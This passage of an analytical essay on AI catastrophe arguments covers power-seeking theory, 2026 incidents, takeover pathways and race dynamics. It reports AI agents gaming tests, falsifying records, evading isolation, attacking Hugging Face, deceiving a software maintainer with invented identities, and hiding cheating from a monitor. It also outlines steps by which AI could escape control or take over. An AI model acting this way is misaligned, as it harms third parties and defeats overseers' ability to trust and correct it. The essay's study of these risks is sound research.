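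In the simplest case, the agent can end up in one of three states, including "switched off", and its reward depends only on which one. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In two of them, "switched off" has the highest reward and the agent goes there, while in the other four it avoids the off switch. With *n* other final states, "switched off" is best in only one of every *n* + 1 assignments.

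The theorem extends this counting argument to more complicated environments. If one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a matching copy of everything the other choice offers, plus others, then the first choice is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's real score.

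Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from it, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. The average covers many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose freely between two final states has a power of 2/3, and with nine final states the power is 9/10. Power in this sense means having options, whatever one happens to want.

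The proof assumes an agent that always chooses perfectly, in a finite world that it can observe completely. No real system meets these conditions, although Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise. Turner later came to regard the focus on perfect choosers as a mistake. The proof also counts every assignment of rewards equally, while developers try to choose good ones. Having many options doesn't necessarily mean oppressing anybody. The same result implies that an agent in a room with a vase would tend to leave it unbroken, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power would disempower others.

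### How little may follow from it

The philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, and asks what it would then do. He proves that if it has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, it is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that allow it more choices later.

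The second bias is toward keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between prizes A and B, but could first change its desires in a way that would make it choose A. If it changes them, the only possible outcome is A with new desires. If it keeps them, it can have either A or B with its old desires. Keeping its desires therefore gives it access to two of the three possible outcomes, so if each is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will keep its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even this bias, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational in pursuing its goals without trying to preserve them.

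Gallow shows that the third bias, which is the closest to Turner's theorem, needn't favour survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow also points out that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

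Gallow and Turner's team agree that agents with random goals tend to keep their options open. Gallow is right that an attack on humanity would take much more than this tendency. But random goals are a poor model of a trained system, which weakens both the theorem and his reassurance. Training might give a system modest, useful goals, but it might also reward success at long, difficult tasks, where persistence and extra resources help. Gallow says the question needs careful empirical work, and much more evidence became available in 2026.

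### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence comes from the attack in July 2026 that alarmed Amodei. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did and wrote in their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report.

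From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, because the specified flaw could not be used in this way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could use a shared system as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined it.

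Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the secret code for any task. They hesitated to submit it because they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject an improperly obtained code. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have had perfect scores immediately. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. About 7% of the records contain actions the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small trials of this kind. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing.

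The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. About 700 took part, including over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack. The investigators classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. They found that 97 agents showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of them.

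Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered this manipulative. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did so.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. The broad outline is more reliable, because they could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account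 by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

### The agent that deceived a maintainer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own hacking exercises had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that this happened in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, which tested seven models. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

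In the most serious case, which Christiano described in Toronto, the agent researched a software project's maintainers, then invented identities to get its malicious code approved. When people challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in pursuing its task, which is how Hinton expects dangerous subgoals to arise. But AISI does not know exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that lies to people it believes are imaginary is less worrying than one that knowingly lies to real people, although either would have sent the maintainer the same messages.

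### Cheating that spreads between agents

The two incidents were accidents, so it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating under controlled conditions, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code that fooled the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

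| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |
| Only honest work in the team's shared record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the difference between the first two rows to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

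Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In the next round 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Many gave it as their reason for copying the cheat. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied fell from 86% to 44%, but for GPT-5.6 Luna it fell only from 95% to 81%. Some of the cheating may have come from poor judgement about what people wanted, rather than indifference to it. That is still a failure of alignment, since the instructions plainly prohibited the cheat. The agents may also have copied because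 the record showed them code that worked, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

### Whether a machine needs a survival instinct

LeCun has long argued that people who fear AI are attributing animal instincts to machines. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that animals have a drive to survive because they evolved through competition, and that machines, which did not, would have no such drive unless somebody built one in. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem partly in response to this view.

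The July incident supports LeCun on the narrow point, because many agents showed little attachment to their survival. Some agreed to experiments that could end their runs, and one got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it had little to lose.

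But these same agents joined in breaking into another company's computers, so the lack of a survival instinct is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. The argument about subgoals doesn't depend on such an instinct. The agent in Turner's theorem avoids shutdown only because it can usually get more reward by staying on, and it would choose shutdown if the rewards were different.

LeCun could reply that developers shouldn't build systems that pursue goals so stubbornly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons to expect such systems anyway, including their economic value and the possibility that training produces them even if nobody intends it. Wijk and colleagues describe the main model behind the July attack as "highly-persistent", a quality customers want in an agent that has to finish a long job. Developers who are only trying to build an agent that doesn't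 give up could therefore also give it something that works like a survival drive.

### Whether the tests provoke the behaviour

All three cases involved unusual conditions. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and so was every faulty problem Vaid set. AISI had given its agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

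The totals can also mislead readers about how common the behaviour was. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But agents could join only if they found the board, and nearly all of those on it at the time joined.

Ordinary work contains impossible tasks too. Programmers often deal with faulty tests and contradictory instructions, and they need an agent to report these problems. An impossible task might explain why an agent misbehaved, but few users would find that reassuring. AISI also found that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

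The objection is stronger against estimates of how often agents will misbehave. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Nobody can calculate the risk for an ordinary user from 122 runs of a hacking exercise, or from experiments whose designer planted the first cheat. The three cases show only that some agents trained with present methods will cheat, deceive and break into computers in some circumstances, which is enough for the Goals premise as stated.

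### Whether better training is solving the problem

Claude Opus 5.5's performance in Vaid's experiments is the best evidence that training can prevent cheating. When it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every OpenAI model in the same comparison became more likely to cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

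Thorstad gives a more general reason for optimism. The classic examples of wrong goals, such as the system that collected keys, involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, as in a scenario of Russell's. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

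A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents also understood that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. They went ahead anyway, so the problem was that they cared too little about what people wanted, and a better understanding of morality wouldn't necessarily fix that.

The result for Opus 5.5 may not carry over to other settings either. Claude Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's test, comes from the same company. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. 84 clean results are also consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean up to about 42 cheats among 1,200 agents.

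Training against cheating can also teach a model to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention.

Opus 5.5 still did much better than other models on the same task, and developers may be able to build on whatever caused this. To show they had solved the problem, they would need similar results on long tasks with many agents working together, since those were the conditions in July.

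### From seeking a score to seeking power

Researchers have observed score-seeking many times, in experiments and in real incidents, but they infer a lasting aim to take power. A system with such an aim would pursue power across different tasks, even when power did not improve its score.

The behaviour in July mostly fits the simpler explanation. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted control of those computers for its own sake would have had good reason to continue.

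Vaid's results are also evidence against a lasting aim. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

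A tendency can return, however, without any agent remembering it. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. According to OpenAI, it erased one by switching to a fresh system on 6 July, and two days later new agents had built another. The tendency presumably came from their training and their situation, so deleting the messages did not remove it. It still doesn't amount to a plan, because an agent can break rules repeatedly without pursuing a larger goal.

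The July agents did seek power in a limited way, as the argument about subgoals predicts. Of the 100 whose motives the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining access to shared computers or login credentials. They wanted resources that might later help their score. If agents treat power as a means in this way, a more ambitious task could give them reason to acquire much more of it, even without a lasting aim. Thorstad asks whether anything would restrain them before they disempowered humanity. The agent that vetoed the email showed some restraint, but restraint often failed during the attack.

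Training may instead produce a lasting aim that the system conceals. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, but it would not be evidence of a hidden aim either. It would be more informative to learn whether agents like those in July would do something much worse if circumstances allowed. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

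## How AI could cause a catastrophe

The Harm premise covers four ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Misaligned systems that seek control might take over if they are capable enough. Even if AI has no aims of its own, people might use it as a weapon, or a small group might use it to seize power. People might also gradually lose their influence as AI replaces them. Better alignment would help mainly against a takeover by AI systems.

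### Takeover by misaligned systems

To take over, misaligned systems would first have to escape their developers' control, or gain influence while still appearing to be under it. They would then have to acquire money, computers and human help before anyone noticed and stopped them. Once people did notice, the systems would have to defeat human efforts to stop them, and afterwards keep the power stations and chip factories running.

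An AI that seized power might not need robots to run the factories. Robots can't yet replace the millions of people who do that work, but after a coup most engineers keep working for whoever is in charge. An AI that controlled a government's money, communications or weapons might rule through people in the same way. There are more chances to stop it at the earlier steps, when people can monitor AI systems, limit what they can access and shut down the data centres they run on. A failed attempt to take power would also warn everyone else.

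The incidents of 2026 are evidence only about those early steps. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that since the attack on Hugging Face, agents have attacked several other websites, including a gym-booking site and an Australian government healthcare site, without doing significant damage. 80,000 Hours warns that a similar swarm might do far more harm to a bank or a hospital. That is reasonable, but breaking into a computer is much easier than keeping control of it once its owner tries to get it back. Even the botnet that Amodei fears would not amount to a takeover unless it survived people disconnecting and rebuilding the machines.

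### Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a capable model that will help, so they must defeat a developer's safeguards or find a model without any. They don't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt the technology. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical of most catastrophe arguments, concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

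They also point out that a biological attack requires more than information. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Governments can intervene at each of these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material. A pathogen would also have to spread widely before people contained it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which followed a RAND exercise on AI and biological threats, lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities governments should have.

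To use invented numbers, suppose an attack has four stages and a group has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all four is 0.16%. If AI made one stage certain, that chance would rise to 0.8%. If 50 such groups tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about 8% to about 33%. The remaining stages would still stop most groups, but that may not be enough if AI also leads more people to think an attack is worth attempting.

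With cyberattacks, the outcome depends more on whether attackers or defenders benefit most from the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The transition to the internet was rougher, and they write that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too.

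A cyberattack would cause a catastrophe only if it disabled many essential services for longer than people could manage without them. Defenders can sometimes distribute a software fix to millions of computers within hours, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly. A temporary advantage for attackers could therefore cause many more deaths in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Seizure of power by a small group

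Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the protests that the tsar's government had ordered them to suppress. A group whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would need far fewer accomplices.

The group would need AI systems that were loyal to it rather than to the company or state that officially owned them. It would also need enough control over weapons or essential services to make other people obey, and would have to keep the plan secret until it had that control. Engineers could discover the hidden loyalty and report it, the army could refuse to hand over its weapons, and foreign governments could sabotage the data centres. The group's AI would also have to be ahead of everyone else's. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the best models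 within months, which would make it difficult to stay dominant for long. But a coup can be over in days, so a lead of a few months might be enough.

There is less direct evidence that AI could help someone seize power than there is for misuse or misaligned behaviour. The case rests on how much past rulers depended on cooperation, and on a forecast that AI will remove that dependence. This risk also complicates the response to misuse, because restricting the most capable models to a few companies would make them harder for terrorists to get but would leave those companies, or a government that controls them, better placed to seize power.

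### Gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves gradually and no AI seizes power. Governments and markets serve people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI could do all the work, institutions could prosper while neglecting the people they once depended on.

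Each decision that leads to a catastrophe can look reasonable. A company that replaces its analysts with AI saves money, and a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations works faster. Later they find it hard to go back, because the people who knew how to do the work have left. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes the danger to ordinary incentives, which could produce it even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

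*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which workers displaced by AI can no longer afford basic necessities. A country made richer by AI could afford to prevent such poverty. Suppose a country has an annual income of 100, of which 60 is wages. AI triples its income to 300, but wages fall to 30. A tax of about 11% on the other 270 would replace the lost wages. The difficulty is political, because workers whose labour nobody needs can't win such a tax by striking, and their votes protect them only while elections still determine what the government does.

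This process would take years, which gives people time to notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, says they all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful, because local opposition has already stopped some data centres and mass unemployment would presumably provoke much more. But a country or company that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals, and that risk could persuade voters to accept changes they disliked.

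In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI does not have to develop in this direction, because developers could build more tools that make people better at their jobs. They attribute the present preference for replacing workers partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If they are right, people can choose differently. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about those same economic incentives, which are harder to change than a culture.

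### Why extinction is harder than catastrophe

Each of these routes could lead to a catastrophe without killing everyone. Pandemics, wars and coups have happened many times, so history offers some evidence of how they start and how people recover. Human extinction has no precedent. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and left the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

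RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, without considering whether an AI would try to do so.

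They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But the team did consider two extinction threats plausible: an engineered pandemic, and the secret production of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, in quantities smaller than the world's annual output of plastic.

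Even a catastrophic pandemic could fall far short of causing human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of about 8.2 billion people, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%, including people in communities that had isolated themselves. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore need to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed.

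The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible.

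The most doubtful requirement is that the AI have human extinction as an explicit objective. An AI that controlled the Earth's resources could wipe people out without meaning to, as people have done to other species. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, then take as long as it liked to find the survivors.

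This reply is convincing if a takeover comes first. The obstacles RAND identified would matter much less to an AI once nobody could resist it. The chance of extinction then depends largely on the chance of a takeover, which the study barely discusses. The study's conclusions are also three people's judgements about three methods. A very capable AI might find a fourth, although that possibility isn't evidence that one exists.

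### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives the fullest account of why AI might never become so powerful. They consider AI important but "normal", like electricity and the internet. By this they mean that it is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

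Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argue that the idea of intelligence blurs the difference between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends partly on what other people let it do. A program might be the best trader in the world, but it can't lose a bank's money unless someone gives it access to an account. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

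Their second argument is that new technology changes society slowly. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, and people start to use them. Organisations, laws and training change to suit the technology only after that, and this takes decades. In a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators and were disappointed with the results. A better approach, reorganising the whole factory around the assembly line, took 40 years to develop.

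"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether AI can far surpass people at many of the tasks that would give it power. Chess rewards fast computation, but election forecasts are limited mainly by what anyone can know in advance. People can also use AI to improve their own performance, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

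They think people can control AI without aligning it, and write in the guide that "it doesn't even seem particularly hard". Ordinary safeguards include giving a program only the access its task requires, recording what it does and cutting it off automatically if something looks wrong. These can work even if nobody knows the program's goals.

Since some safeguards will fail, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The main alternative, nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. They consider this brittle because the techniques are widely known and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. If nonproliferation delays the spread of these models by only a few months, they argue, governments should use those months to fix hospital software and improve biological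 screening, which would help against both human and AI attackers. They admit that the US federal government has a poor record on such work.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects most of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is sufficient. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence.

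### How the rival view has fared in 2026

The economic part of the view has held up well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed in May that AI had so far affected jobs slowly, since economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He disagreed about the risks, which he considered abnormal because even developers can't predict what new models will be able to do.

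ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as evidence that AI is spreading uniquely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that having access to a product is different from using it to change how one works. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But these figures predate 2026, and software companies have since adopted AI agents much faster.

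Narayanan argues that even in software, the slowest stage has hardly begun. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, projects would go only 1.5 times as fast. His team also found that over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. He points out that an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time is hard to trust with anything important.

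Unreliability limits harmful uses of AI much less than beneficial ones, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs to succeed only once. The same is true of the other bottlenecks. Narayanan says that even a superintelligence could not quickly cure cancer, because clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. Trials delay a company that wants to sell a medicine, but nothing comparable delays someone who only wants to do damage. He and Kapoor accept this about human attackers, and it applies equally to an AI agent that ignores the rules.

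The attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to explain. In the guide they wrote that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against an accident inside an AI company. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years, but that models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

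Their emphasis on ordinary safeguards fits the attack better. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to Lawfare. On this reading, OpenAI could have prevented the attack with competent engineering, without first solving alignment. That may well be true, but OpenAI had the expertise and a strong incentive to contain its agents, and it still failed. The safeguards have to work in real companies, where people are in a hurry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Accidents that are normal in this sense can still be catastrophic.

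Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework since the attack. Narayanan discussed it in October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and called for a broad range of defences, centred on resilience but including alignment. This is a defensible general answer to the incidents, since nobody should rely on alignment alone, but it doesn't explain how resilience would stop an agent capable of taking over.

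They have conceded more about recursive self-improvement. The guide says that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it, and in July Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still denies that self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result fits other evidence that agents are much worse at work nobody can check automatically, but it applies only to the agents they tested.

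### Observations that would separate the two views

Both sides have made claims that people can test, although no single result would settle the argument.

| What to observe | If AI is a normal technology | If capability readily becomes power |
|---|---|---|
| Political forecasting and persuasion | Trained people with simple tools keep up | AI moves well ahead of them |
| Open-ended research | Agents still need people's judgement long after they master checkable tasks | Agents soon manage without it |
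| Attacks by agents or their users | Damage may surge, then falls as defences improve | Damage grows with each generation, even where defences are good |
| Important decisions | People keep them, even when AI is cheaper | Organisations hand them to AI and can't easily take them back |

Attacks on well-defended targets would be especially informative. If agents break out only where safeguards were left off, better engineering may be enough. But if they repeatedly defeat safeguards that competent people have installed and tested, control without alignment is much harder than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Investigators would also need to know about failed attacks to work out how often the defences succeeded.

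Employment and economic growth are poor tests of the danger of an AI takeover. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". Even if they are right, an AI company could lose control of a system before the technology had changed most people's jobs.

Gradual disempowerment needs a different test because both sides expect slow change. Narayanan agrees that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, but he thinks people can prevent it through politics. The test is whether organisations that delegate decisions to AI can still take them back, which a hospital or tax office could check by switching its AI off for a week.

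## Whether competition and weak rules keep safety behind

According to the Competition premise, the people who run AI companies don't have a strong enough reason to be careful, even though a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else. A company that takes extra time over safety may lose to one that doesn't, and the law does too little to stop either from hurrying.

### How a race lowers safety

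*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could keep safety behind even when every team understands the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level. If it chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

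How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the closest rival must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore stays behind only if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the most safety the leader can afford is

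s = Δ / e

or full safety, if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind each other's victory half as much, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60%. It can't choose 0.5 in the second case without risking defeat, because the rival could then win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better for the rival than the payoff of 0.25 it gets by staying behind.

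Both teams would prefer an agreement on full safety. At an enmity of 0.5, it would raise the leader's prospects from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader kept to the agreement, the rival could do even better by breaking it and winning with a safety of almost 0.8.

### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the danger. The table applies their formulas to two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1.

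| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Disaster is least likely when no team knows its own strength or its rivals', because a team then gains little by cutting safety, which probably won't change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. At the lower enmity, though, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if no team knows any team's strength and 83% otherwise.

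These results would be a poor reason for companies to keep secrets, because in the model each team chooses once and nobody can make a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is still holding back. Real companies make such decisions every few months, so this model is closer to their situation. Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough. If so, clear evidence of danger might slow companies down without a law, provided they agreed about the evidence.

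Armstrong and colleagues left out several other things, as they acknowledge, including uncertainty about capabilities and differences in how much each team dislikes the others. The race in their model also has a single prize and no small accidents that teams could learn from. Most importantly, every precaution slows a team down. Some real precautions, such as months of testing, do slow development, but others improve the product, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

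Companies would still have reasons to hurry if the race ended. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the effect of competition from two others: companies value early rewards more than late ones, and they don't bear all of the harm they might cause. A monopolist would still prefer early rewards, and the public would still bear most of the damage.

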